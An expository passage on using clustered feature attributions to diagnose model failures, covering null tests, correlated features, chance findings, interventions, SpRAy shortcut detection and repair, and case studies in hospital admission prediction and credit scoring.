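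Agreement between explanation methods is only moderate evidence that a group reflects a shared reason. LIME and Kernel SHAP both query the model with altered inputs, some of them unrealistic, so they can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, in which case the agreement is partly a product of the training.

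Silva, in *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection*, uses a tool called *Visagreement* to examine where feature attribution methods disagree in case studies on seven data sets. The model was much less accurate on the decisions where the methods disagreed most than on those where they agreed most. Explanations may therefore be least dependable for the model's errors, which is a problem for anyone who groups errors by their explanations. Disagreement wasn't related to two measures of explanation quality, and no particular features seemed to cause it.

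The number of groups can also depend on the explanation method. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 simple models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of a penalty that keeps the weights small. Bensmail then clustered the models by their explanations. LIME gave two groups for every split, while SHAP gave three for 56 of the splits, two for 19 and four or more for the rest. Both methods showed that the important genes changed gradually as the penalty weakened, so that finding is more reliable than any count of groups.

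Even with a single method, the groups may depend on which of the model's outputs the analyst explains. Many classifiers calculate a score for each class and turn the difference between the scores into a probability. The probability of default is 73% whether the scores for default and repayment are 1 and 0 or 4 and 3. Suppose a network adds 3 to both scores for everyone in one postcode. This doesn't change anyone's probability, but an analyst who explains only the default score could find a cluster of applicants with a large attribution to postcode. Explaining the probability instead avoids this problem. Bensmail gives the problem as a reason for caution about a few neural networks whose SHAP attributions pointed the opposite way from the rest.

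### Clusters in data without groups

Bensmail also tested what the clustering would return if there were nothing to learn, by shuffling the "tumour" and "normal" labels before training so that they were unrelated to the genes. The resulting models were right 90.6% of the time, worse than always guessing the more common class (93.1%). The procedure still found an average of 2.00 clusters over 20 splits, so finding two clusters is not evidence that two kinds of explanation exist.

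The similarity of the explanations did distinguish the real models from the shuffled ones. With real labels, the explanations for every pair of models had a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with only 51% and 67% of pairs in two versions of the shuffled test.

Bensmail clustered models, representing each by its average explanation for the same 200 patients, whereas the bank clusters individual decisions by one model. The warning about counting clusters also applies to the bank, since k-means works the same way on any table of numbers. The similarity test does not apply, because models trained for the same task might be expected to have similar explanations, while a bank expects its refusals to have various reasons.

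To estimate how well clusters of individual decisions would fit by chance, an analyst can shuffle each column of the attribution matrix separately, run the clustering again, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the spread of each feature's attributions but breaks up the combinations. Suppose half of the bank's refusals have attributions of 0.40 to debt and 0 to credit history, and the other half have the reverse. K-means with two clusters fits these perfectly. After shuffling, about a quarter of the rows have 0.40 for both features and about a quarter have 0 for both, so two clusters leave about half of the variation unexplained.

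If clusters fit the real attributions better than the shuffled ones, the attributions are related in some way, but they might not form separate groups. If applicants were spread evenly along a line from "all debt" to "all credit history", two clusters would leave 25% of the variation unexplained, compared with about 62% after shuffling. The difference is clear, even though any boundary between the clusters would be arbitrary.

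An analyst can look for this problem by calculating a silhouette score for several numbers of clusters. The score measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. A clear peak suggests a real division, while similar scores for different numbers suggest that the algorithm is dividing a continuous range. Bensmail's average scores for SHAP were 0.665, 0.662 and 0.651 for three, four and five clusters. These are fairly high but too similar to give much reason to prefer three clusters to five.

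A different test, which Bensmail used, is to shuffle the labels and retrain the model. If the bank retrained its model on shuffled repayment outcomes and still found much the same group of 25, the group would probably reflect patterns in the applicants' data rather than anything the model had learned about repayment.

Another useful check is whether the procedure can find groups known to exist, for example in artificial data like Lin and Fukuyama's, which they built with two routes to one class. They warn that UMAP, the mapping method they used for their plots, can create false clusters. They also marked the clusters from their XGBoost model of Alzheimer's patients on the neural network's map. Members of the same cluster still tended to be near each other, so the general pattern held across both models, but the gaps between clusters disappeared.

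### One reason split across correlated features

A bank might record both total debt and monthly repayments, which nearly always rise and fall together. A model made of decision trees could use total debt for some applicants and monthly repayments for others. The first set of applicants might have attributions of 0.38 to total debt and 0.02 to monthly repayments, and the second set might have the reverse. The cosine similarity between these explanations is only about 0.1, so a clustering algorithm would probably separate them, even though both sets of applicants have too much debt.

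Bensmail showed something similar with artificial data, in which two columns were interchangeable copies of one signal and 18 others were noise. The procedure sorted 50 models into five groups, which differed only in how they divided the credit between the two copies. The first copy got 98% of the credit in one group and 5% in another. When the data instead had two different signals that were both necessary, the procedure found one group. Bensmail used a single artificial data set, so the result only illustrates that the problem can occur.

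The bank can test for this by adding the attributions for strongly correlated features together before clustering. Both kinds of applicant then have 0.40 for debt, and the two groups merge. Combining attributions this way is usually sensible, but it can hide a useful difference. If one branch had entered monthly repayments incorrectly, the bank would want to know which applicants' decisions had depended on that column.

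Another option is to replace the features with a few principal components, which are uncorrelated. When Bensmail did this with the real gene data, the models formed one group instead of several. This is consistent with correlated genes having caused the separate groups. But keeping only a few components also discards much of the data, which could itself have made the models look more alike.

Correlated features may also make a group disappear when developers retrain the model. Bensmail rebuilt a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and trained it on 20 different samples of the patients. Any two of the resulting models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes, even when both were used to explain the same patients. By contrast, a single model gave nearly the same list for two separate sets of 40 patients. A bank can ignore this instability if it only wants to know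 how its current model makes decisions about people, but a researcher can't ignore it when claiming that there are two kinds of tumour.

### Groups with many errors by chance

If the true error rate is 10%, the chance that a group of 25 contains seven or more errors is about 0.95%. This makes the bank's group look convincing. But if the bank had looked at 100 independent groups of 25, the chance that at least one would have seven or more errors is

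1 − (1 − 0.0095)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The bank would therefore be more likely than not to find such a group even if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

The bank could raise the threshold to nine errors, which at least one of 100 groups would reach by chance less than 5% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that the errors did not influence how the groups were formed. Domino and InfEmbed use the true labels to form groups, so they will produce groups with many errors more often than this calculation predicts.

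The bank can solve this problem with new data. It should first fix the definition of the group, then apply it to applicants who weren't used to find it. This is easy if the definition is a rule. If it is a cluster, the bank can keep the old cluster centres and assign each new applicant to the nearest one. Running the clustering again could produce another group by chance.

Among 100 new members of the group, the bank should expect about 10 errors if the group is ordinary and about 28 if the original rate was accurate. If the problem is real, the result will often be between the two, because the bank picked this group partly for its unusually high error rate. If new cases are hard to get, the bank can set aside half of its data for this test before it starts looking for groups.

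It could also shuffle which refusals count as mistakes, repeat the entire search, and record the worst group each time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar test. The search was for the internal feature of a language model that best separated two sets of examples, and the largest difference in average activation was 31.55. Over 200 searches with shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Each shuffled search also kept only the best of many features, so the comparison accounts for the size of the search.

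### Explanations that fit some people worse than others

A group can also look unusual because the explanations of its members are poor. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured how well surrogates imitated two kinds of black-box model for different demographic groups, using data on finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system. They found significant gaps in fidelity between groups with four popular explanation methods. Training the surrogates with techniques meant to make models more robust reduced the gaps in some settings.

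A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still fit one group poorly. If it matches the model's decisions for 98% of 900 men and 70% of 100 women, its overall fidelity is about 95%. Clustering its explanations might then produce a group of mostly women whose reasons look strange because the surrogate doesn't fit them. The bank can check for this by measuring fidelity separately for each cluster and each demographic group. Silva later found that methods disagree most where the model is least accurate, so it may also help to check groups for which the model makes many errors.

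### Changing the feature and checking the output

A group could pass all these tests without the model relying on credit history in the way the explanations suggest. The most direct test is to intervene by changing credit history and running the model again:

1. Write down what the explanations predict. If each member scored 0.70 and had an attribution of +0.40 to credit history, replacing their credit history with typical values should bring their scores down to about 0.30.
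2. Make the replacement for every member and look at each result. An average fall of 0.20 could mean that half the scores fell by 0.40 and the rest didn't change, in which case the group mixes at least two reasons.
3. Make the same replacement for people refused over debt. Their scores should hardly change.
4. Give the members' credit histories to applicants whom the bank approved, and see whether their scores rise.
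5. Change a different feature for the members, such as postcode, to check that their scores don't respond to just any change.

The combination of results inside and outside the group is more informative than either alone:

| Removing the feature from members | Adding it to other people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Output changes | The model relies on this feature in general |
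| Output changes | No change | The feature matters only together with something else the members share |
| No change | Output changes | The members have another reason that is enough by itself |
| No change | No change | The model probably doesn't rely on the feature |

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source tag both by removing it from horse pictures and by adding it to a picture of a car.

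The size of a change won't always match the attribution, even if the explanation is correct. Applicant G, from the section on single decisions, had an attribution of 0.25 to debt. Replacing G's debt with typical values would lower the expected score by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, because G's debt and credit history have an extra effect together. The bank should therefore worry more about changes in the wrong direction, or no change at all, than about small differences in size.

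A bigger problem is that edits can create unrealistic inputs, and a model may respond to what is unrealistic instead of to the missing feature. One solution for images is a counterfactual generator, which makes realistic changes until the model's answer changes. Delzer and Bender describe a network that was supposed to recognise smiles. The generator changed the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark bolder, without changing the person's mouth, which is good evidence that the network relied on the watermark.

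Interventions inside a model can also be too strong to be informative. In *Steering grids*, researchers boosted a cluster of features while the model answered unrelated prompts about a recipe, an engine and a tyre. The measured effect never appeared at strengths up to 5, but appeared in 50% to 80% of answers at a strength of 10. A test at that strength would reveal little about what the features normally do.

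Krishna and colleagues describe an alternative called "remove and retrain", in which developers retrain the model without the features that an explanation ranks highest. This avoids giving a model inputs unlike those it learned from. However, developers must be able to retrain the model, and the test is run on a new model that may use a correlated feature instead. If the bank removed total debt, the new model could do just as well with monthly repayments, even if the old one had relied on total debt.

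### Re-testing SpRAy when exceptions are rare

SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, found the source tag in a data set where about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Delzer and Bender gave it a harder test in April 2026. They trained networks on pictures where a shortcut matched the label almost all the time, then checked whether SpRAy could sort the pictures by that shortcut. They used five data sets:

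| Pictures | What should determine the label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling faces | Whether the person is smiling | How opaque an added watermark is |
| Blond hair | Hair colour | Gender |
| Breast cancer tissue | Signs of cancer | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Ovarian follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

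Each of the first four data sets had two variants. In the symmetric variants, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of cases in both classes. For example, 98% of dark squares had a bright background and 98% of bright squares had a dark one. In the asymmetric variants, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of one class and half of the other. Each variant had only 800 training pictures, so there were eight examples of each rare combination, such as a dark square on a dark background. The correlation in the follicle pictures was natural, and every combination had at least 93 training examples.

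The problem did not show up in ordinary validation accuracy. On the symmetric squares, the network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation pictures, which had the same correlation as the training pictures. On new pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst combination.

SpRAy produced labels good enough for further experiments in five of the nine variants: both versions of the squares, the symmetric smiling faces, the asymmetric tissue pictures and the follicles. Delzer and Bender dropped the other four. (One sentence in their paper lists the symmetric smiling faces among them, but the tables and later discussion show that they dropped the asymmetric version.)

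Some of the five were barely usable. Only six of the 30 pictures in SpRAy's group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark belonged there. The results were nearly perfect only for the squares, where the shortcut was simple and covered most of the picture.

SpRAy also required a lot of human guidance. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups were such different sizes, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They tried many settings, and the best network layer varied between data sets. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

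### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Delzer and Bender were looking for groups based on hospital and gender, but SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by something else. It separated tissue pictures with a black bar across them from the rest, and it grouped people in the hair pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures. But the black bar happened to appear only in pictures of healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it. Adding the bar to pictures of cancerous tissue would be a simple way to test this, but they left that for future work.

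In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to use a planted signal as a shortcut, then tested whether feature attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples could reveal it. None of these methods worked well when users didn't know about the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model didn't use.

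Grouping may help, since black bars are easier to notice in a row of pictures than in a single heatmap. It is encouraging that SpRAy separated the pictures with black bars without anyone looking for the bars, although they are a very conspicuous shortcut. InfEmbed later grouped errors caused by planted signals, including a blur, but a person still had to work out what the responsible training examples had in common.

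### Repairing a model with the groups

If a group reflects a real shortcut, developers should be able to use it to repair the model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing this:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network but gives more weight to groups on which it does badly.
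- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and trains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters pictures until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the correct answer hasn't changed, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.

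All of these except CFKD require labels showing which pictures have the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Where there are two figures, the first is for true labels and the second for SpRAy's.

| Variant | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
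|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6, 86.8 | 78.6, 76.1 | 61.3, 64.2 | 52.1, 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4, 90.4 | 85.2, 76.2 | 77.1, 76.8 | 73.9, 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7, 57.0 | 65.9, 64.6 | 56.3, 59.6 | 57.5, 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
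| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1, 75.8 | 81.5, 76.5 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.8, 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8, 68.8 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.2, 73.5 | 82.7, 76.1 |

Imperfect groups were still useful. Across the five variants with both kinds of label, P-ClArC improved accuracy by an average of 13.9 percentage points with true labels and 10.7 with SpRAy's labels. RR-ClArC improved it by 15.4 and 12.1 points, respectively. DFR lost more of its benefit, with its improvement falling from 5.9 points to 2.0.

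But repairs based on SpRAy's groups could also do harm. RR-ClArC made the follicle network worse. On the asymmetric tissue pictures, P-ClArC with SpRAy's labels raised average accuracy by about one percentage point but reduced accuracy on the worst combination from 42.1% to 32.2%. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the repair worked.

RR-ClArC did better on the symmetric squares with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, so label accuracy can't explain the difference. Delzer and Bender think such swings came mainly from how they chose between settings. They picked whichever setting did best on the validation pictures, which in most variants included only two examples of each rare combination. A model that is right about 40% of such pictures has a 16% chance of getting both right. If a developer tried 20 independent settings of that quality, there would be a 97%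 chance that at least one got both right. This is the same problem as finding a bad group by chance, and more validation pictures of the rare combinations would reduce it.

CFKD did best in six of the nine variants and second best in two. It doesn't require anyone to find the groups first, and it adds examples of the rare combinations. However, it needs a teacher who can judge every altered picture. In these tests, the teacher was another network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer might not have such data in practice. All the tests used the same network design, two classes and one intended shortcut at a time, so the methods could rank differently in other settings.

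CFKD failed only on the asymmetric tissue pictures, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked through the altered pictures but couldn't see what had gone wrong. Some changes affected the cells and others mainly the colour, and without expert knowledge of tissue they couldn't reliably tell whether the network and the teacher had classified them correctly.

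## Diagnosing failures in practice: hospital admission and credit scoring

Unlike Delzer and Bender, who had no expert help with their tissue pictures, Krause and colleagues spent a year working with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at NYU Langone Medical Center in New York, both of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper. The models are old, but the case study follows a diagnosis from the first accuracy figures to a decision about which model to use.

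When the hospital's emergency department admits a patient, preparing a bed takes about two hours, and the patient occupies an emergency bed in the meantime. Staff could start sooner if a model predicted admissions early. The team used only the drugs that doctors had ordered, because these were the earliest recorded clue to the outcome. Each patient's record was a row of 398 binary values, one for each drug.

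The first data set covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom the hospital had admitted. The team trained four kinds of model on 1,196 patients and tested them on the other 4,784. They compared the models by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a random admitted patient gets a higher score than a random patient who went home. One model was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52. The other three reached 0.79 or 0.80 despite working quite differently, so the data may have limited their performance. The team chose a neural network with an AUC of 0.80 and tried to explain its predictions.

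### Removing drugs until the prediction changes

They adapted an algorithm by David Martens and Foster Provost that explains a prediction by deleting features:

1. Take away each of the patient's drugs in turn and see how far the score moves.
2. Remove the drug whose absence moves the score most.
3. Repeat with the remaining drugs until the prediction changes.
4. Report the removed drugs as the explanation.

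Suppose the model predicts admission for any score above 0.53, and a patient who received vancomycin, ibuprofen and sodium chloride scores 0.80. Removing vancomycin alone would lower the score to 0.60, and removing either of the others would change it less, so the algorithm removes vancomycin first. The score is still above 0.53, so the algorithm removes a second drug. If removing sodium chloride as well lowers the score to 0.45, the explanation is "vancomycin and sodium chloride". The algorithm never adds drugs, because an unrelated drug with a strong effect could outweigh everything else in the record.

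The original algorithm produced no explanation for some patients, so Krause and colleagues modified it to produce one for every patient. When no single removal changed the score, their version removed a drug at random and later restored any drug that turned out not to matter. If the prediction stayed the same even with every drug removed, it listed all of the patient's drugs as the explanation.

Patients with exactly the same explanation form a group, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a distance measure or a number of clusters. However, a single extra drug in the explanation puts a patient in a different group. The team mostly set aside groups of 20 patients or fewer. A model that produces many long explanations, each covering only a few patients, may have memorised individual cases.

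### The odds ratio of a group

The team then checked whether each group's drugs were informative about admission. Let pₑ and nₑ be the numbers of admitted and discharged patients in the group, and pₜ and nₜ the numbers among everyone else. The odds ratio is

OR = (pₑ / nₑ) / (pₜ / nₜ),

and its 95% confidence interval is

exp( ln OR ± 1.96 √(1/pₑ + 1/nₑ + 1/pₜ + 1/nₜ) ).

Suppose 24 of the 40 patients in a group were admitted, compared with 1,268 of the other 4,744 patients. The odds of admission are 1.5 in the group and about 0.36 outside it, so the odds ratio is 4.1, with an interval from 2.2 to 7.8. If only 11 patients in the group were admitted, the ratio would be about 1.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.1. The group's drugs would then not clearly indicate whether a patient would be admitted.

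The ratio depends on what happened to the patients, not on what the model predicted, so it can reveal a weakness that accuracy doesn't. If 27% of a group needed admission, the same as everyone else, a model that predicts discharge for the whole group is right 73% of the time, even though group membership doesn't help predict admission. Searching many groups also calls for caution here, since about 5 in every 100 uninformative groups will have an interval that excludes 1 by chance.

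### What was wrong with the medication model

The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip. Doctors use it to deliver other drugs or to rehydrate patients, so it is a poor guide to how ill someone is. The model misclassified many patients in this group, and the odds ratio was not significantly different from 1. Grouping the explanations showed that the model relied on this weak signal more often than on any other set of drugs, which a single explanation could not have shown.

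The group unexpectedly contained both predicted admissions and predicted discharges, and the team had to open the individual records to find out why. The model predicted admission when sodium chloride came with other drugs and discharge when it was the patient's only drug. The discharge pattern may be an artefact of the method. If the model would also predict discharge for a patient with no drugs, then removing sodium chloride doesn't change the prediction, but the rule for unchanged predictions still makes it the explanation. Only some of the group's predictions would then depend on sodium chloride.

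Sorting the groups by how close their odds ratio was to 1 revealed more weaknesses in the model. One explanation consisted of ipratropium and albuterol, which treat asthma and chronic lung disease. The model predicted discharge for these patients, but their admission rate was the same as in the whole data set. The individual records showed that they had received no other drugs. Their inputs were identical, so no model could have separated those who needed admission from those who didn't.

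Another weak group had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent given before some scans. This group had a high error rate and an odds ratio close to 1. The medical explanation is that doctors order a scan when they suspect a problem, but whether the patient stays depends on the result, which was not in the data. A single explanation from this group might still look sensible, since a patient who needs a scan may well be seriously ill. Some other drugs in the records did separate the two outcomes, but the team chose not to use them because a rule built on the test patients might not hold for anyone else.

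Other groups were reassuring. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, and furosemide, which treats heart failure, were strongly associated with admission. Ibuprofen was associated with discharge, as were painkillers or anti-nausea drugs given with a drip.

### Half the patients with no medication

To supply the missing scan results, the team decided to add each patient's final diagnosis. This required collecting new data, which covered 154,580 patients, 1,709 drugs and 15,422 diagnoses. For comparison, they first trained models on the drugs alone. The training set grew from 1,196 patients to 30,916, yet the best test AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.68.

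A plot of the scores showed many patients at one value. The explanations for that value revealed 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of the test set. The next-largest group, whose explanation was ibuprofen, had 2,011. The model predicted discharge for everyone without medication, which would make sense if they had needed no treatment. But the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them, or 18%, only slightly below the overall rate of 20%, so many of these patients were probably not mild cases. Krause and colleagues suspected a fault in how the data had been captured.

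Only the size of the group could reveal this, because one patient who received no drugs is not unusual. The empty records also help explain the fall in AUC. In roughly a quarter of the possible pairs of an admitted and a discharged patient, both records were empty, so the model could only guess between them. The first data set had not included such patients, and leaving them out of the second brought the best AUC back to 0.80.

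### Diagnoses that gave away the answer

Adding the diagnoses raised the best test AUC from 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures include the patients without medication, so part of the gain probably came from having any information at all about them.

The groups showed that almost every explanation of the new model's decisions now consisted of diagnoses, with sepsis and small bowel obstruction among the strongest signs of admission. The ambiguous drugs had vanished from the explanations, while clear indicators such as vancomycin and ibuprofen remained. The largest group contained 2,619 patients with the diagnosis "Unspecified". The team learned that a former policy had let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so for many of these patients, the missing diagnosis resulted from the admission the model was supposed to predict. The hospital had admitted 2,105 of them, or 80%, and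 the team couldn't explain the rest.

This problem, called label leakage, occurs when an input carries information about the answer that would not be available when making a real prediction. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient when they make the final diagnosis, so a model that waits for the diagnosis can't save much of the two hours. Krause and colleagues compared such a model to a lookup table of admission rates for each diagnosis.

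They concluded that the medication model was more useful despite its lower AUC. Staff who knew which groups of predictions were more reliable could accept a prediction based on vancomycin but wait for the doctor's decision when the prediction was based on a contrast agent. The team that reached this conclusion included the model's developers, and it did not measure whether either model shortened anyone's wait.

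A feature ranking for the whole model would also have exposed much of this leak, because diagnoses dominated nearly every prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used rankings to demonstrate the same mistake. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from a public database called MIMIC-IV, and reached an AUROC of about 0.97. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors, but staff finalise these codes only after the patient has left.

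Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models with MIMIC data. In 92 of them, the model predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay. The database's documentation warns against this. The researchers advise fixing the moment of prediction first, then using only the data that the hospital's system had stored by that moment. Other dates can mislead, since even the flag that marks a condition as present on admission is added after the coding is finished.

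More recent admission models suggest that a model can predict well without late information. According to *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, models that used only information from triage, the first assessment on arrival, have reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set arrival as the starting time for 387,407 visits to exclude later laboratory results.

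### Three experiments on a credit model

In a 2020 paper, Chan and colleagues described how an expert used SUBPLEX, the tool for clustering attribution vectors, to examine a neural network that accepted or rejected credit applications. The data covered 6,600 applicants with 37 features.

In the first experiment, the expert wanted to know which reasons the model used for different applicants. One cluster had no large attributions, so the expert removed it. The remaining clusters relied on:

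- recent credit enquiries and delinquent accounts
- the average age of the applicant's accounts
- an external estimate of risk
- an unknown delinquency status over the past year
- a payment 30 days late over the past year

The last two may be a single reason. They are two possible values of the same field, which the data set stores in separate columns, so the clustering treats them as unrelated features. (The paper also counts five clusters before the removal and five after it, without explaining the extra one.)

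Removing the cluster of applicants with no large attributions made the other clusters easier to read, but it also removed the applicants who most needed attention. If the attributions add up to the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline, as SHAP values do, these applicants either scored close to the baseline or had many small attributions. The model may have had little useful information about them.

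In the second experiment, the expert replaced the features the model had relied on most with random numbers, retrained the model and clustered the new attributions. These now formed two clear groups. For about a third of applicants, the model relied on two columns that recorded a clean payment history, while for the rest no feature stood out. A global ranking would have put the two payment columns at the top without showing that they mattered for only the first group.

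The expert concluded that the model's decisions about the larger group were inconsistent. Chan and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the two groups, so it isn't clear that the model was less accurate on the larger one. The removal was also incomplete, because one of the columns the model then used, "current and never delinquent", is another value of the field that produced the last two reasons in the first experiment.

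For the third experiment, the expert added features filled with random numbers and retrained the model. The random features had low attributions in clusters with a clear reason, but relatively high attributions in clusters without one. A global average would have obscured this effect, and a single explanation with some weight on a random feature could have been an accident. The expert suspected that the affected applicants were unusual cases with too little influence on training, and considered generating more examples like them. The expert also warned colleagues to be careful with the model's decisions about such applicants.

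The attributions alone don't prove that random numbers changed anyone's result, because attribution methods produce some noise themselves. A direct test would be to replace the random features with new random values and count how many decisions change in each cluster. The affected applicants may also not have been rare. In the second experiment, the group without a clear reason was the majority, although that model had lost its best features.

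### A group that may contain only extreme values

In 2022, Yuan, Chan and colleagues published a revised version of the work with a new example based on loan data. The model was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with a test accuracy of 73.6%. In the example, a fictional analyst called Alice clusters the SHAP values of 1,975 test applicants. The first clusters overlap, so she selects five features and makes a difference in any of them count nine times as much as the same difference in an unselected feature. Three separate groups then appear.

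Alice notices that the average age of an applicant's accounts matters a lot in Group 1. She finds that the values range from 0 to 400 months in that group but mostly fall between 50 and 120 months in the other two. She hypothesizes that the feature matters most when its value is extreme. To check, she splits the inputs into two new groups, one with values below 50 or above 120 months and the other with values in between. The feature's attributions are indeed stronger in the first group.

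Groups based on explanations suggested a hypothesis here, and groups based on inputs made it easy to check. But the result doesn't show that the model applies a different rule to Group 1. Suppose a model adds 0.001 to the score for every month that an applicant's account age exceeds the average of 80 months. Someone at 90 months gets an attribution of 0.01, and someone at 300 months gets 0.22. Clustering could easily separate these two people, even though the model applies the same rule to both. Alice had also chosen to emphasise account age, among other features, which made a group based on it more likely.

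She then selects the applicants on the borders between groups. The model's decisions about them depend more than its decisions about the others on how recently they had applied for credit and whether they had paid their bills on time. The summaries of the three groups would not have shown this.

### From accuracy to groups to single cases, and back

The hospital team worked from overall accuracy down to single cases, and other analysts can follow the same order. They first check the overall accuracy and the distribution of scores, which may already show an oddity such as thousands of identical scores. Next, they sort the groups by size to find the common reasons, and by error rate or odds ratio to find the weak ones. They then open individual records from a suspicious group, especially records with the same explanation and different outcomes. These records, along with knowledge of the subject,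 may suggest a cause. After changing the data or the model, the analysts start again from the overall accuracy.

The remedy depends on what they find:

| What stands out in the group | What the single records show | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The outcomes are no different from everyone else's | Identical inputs with different outcomes | Add a feature that separates them, or leave these cases to a person |
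| The group is far larger than any other | Empty or incomplete records | Repair the data collection and gather new data |
| The predictions are suspiciously good | A feature that staff record with or after the outcome | Remove the feature |
| The model makes many errors | Labels that a knowledgeable person would dispute | Relabel the cases |
| No feature has a large attribution | Unusual cases with few similar examples | Collect more examples, or have the model abstain |

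Abstaining, or leaving some decisions to people, raises a model's accuracy but means it helps with fewer decisions. Suppose a hospital model predicts correctly for 90% of patients in its informative groups, who make up 70% of all patients, and for 73% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 85%. If it abstains on the uninformative groups, its accuracy rises to 90%, but staff get no early prediction for 30% of patients.

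The table doesn't include better training on the same data. Krause and colleagues found that it couldn't fix many of the problems they saw. Those problems called for different features or a close look at biases in the data. Some of their findings were about the hospital itself. For instance, doctors had discharged some patients while giving them drugs that usually indicate a serious condition.

Analysts can also begin with the errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer* examined 27 malignant tumours that a model had classified as benign. Across the group, the attributions to the two main blood markers were about 40% smaller than for correctly detected cancers. Explanations for individual patients revealed two kinds of error. In about 70% of cases, the markers were raised but stayed below the levels at which the model's risk estimate rose sharply, and other features, such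 as a young age, outweighed them. The other 30% had atypical marker profiles. A lower threshold for further tests might catch some of the first kind. The second might need a different marker, but that group included only eight patients.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines language models that detect phishing. An analyst finds a cluster of failures, then reads the SHAP explanations of representative examples to identify the faulty rule. The best model often accepted unwanted messages that looked like professional newsletters.

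Any repair to the data can overturn earlier explanations, so analysts need to recompute them. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports an example from models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Duplicate rows in one data set had leaked the answer into a feature that measured the student's recent accuracy. This feature ranked first of 13, with an average attribution of 1.384. After the researchers rebuilt the data, it fell to fifth, at 0.213. They withdrew their earlier finding that different features mattered most in two data sets, along with the advice about spaced revision they had based on it.

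### Explanations in use at a bank and tested at a hospital

The Singapore bank OCBC uses explanations in a live system for finding money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system, described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scores customers with a tree-based model that uses 280 features. SHAP explains each alert, and a language model turns the attributions into a short written account for the analyst reviewing the alert.

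The yield, or share of alerts that proved correct, was 89%, compared with 61% under the previous system of fixed rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of correct alerts roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The improvement shows that the new model is better than the old rules, but it should not be credited to the explanations. Analysts did say that the written accounts made alerts easier to sort through. Each account covers one customer, so an analyst who wanted to know whether many false alarms had the same reason would have to group the attributions separately.

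Hospital models have been slower to reach routine use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reviewed 32 studies and found that most had only developed or validated a model on past data. One exception supported bed decisions through a live dashboard during the COVID-19 pandemic.

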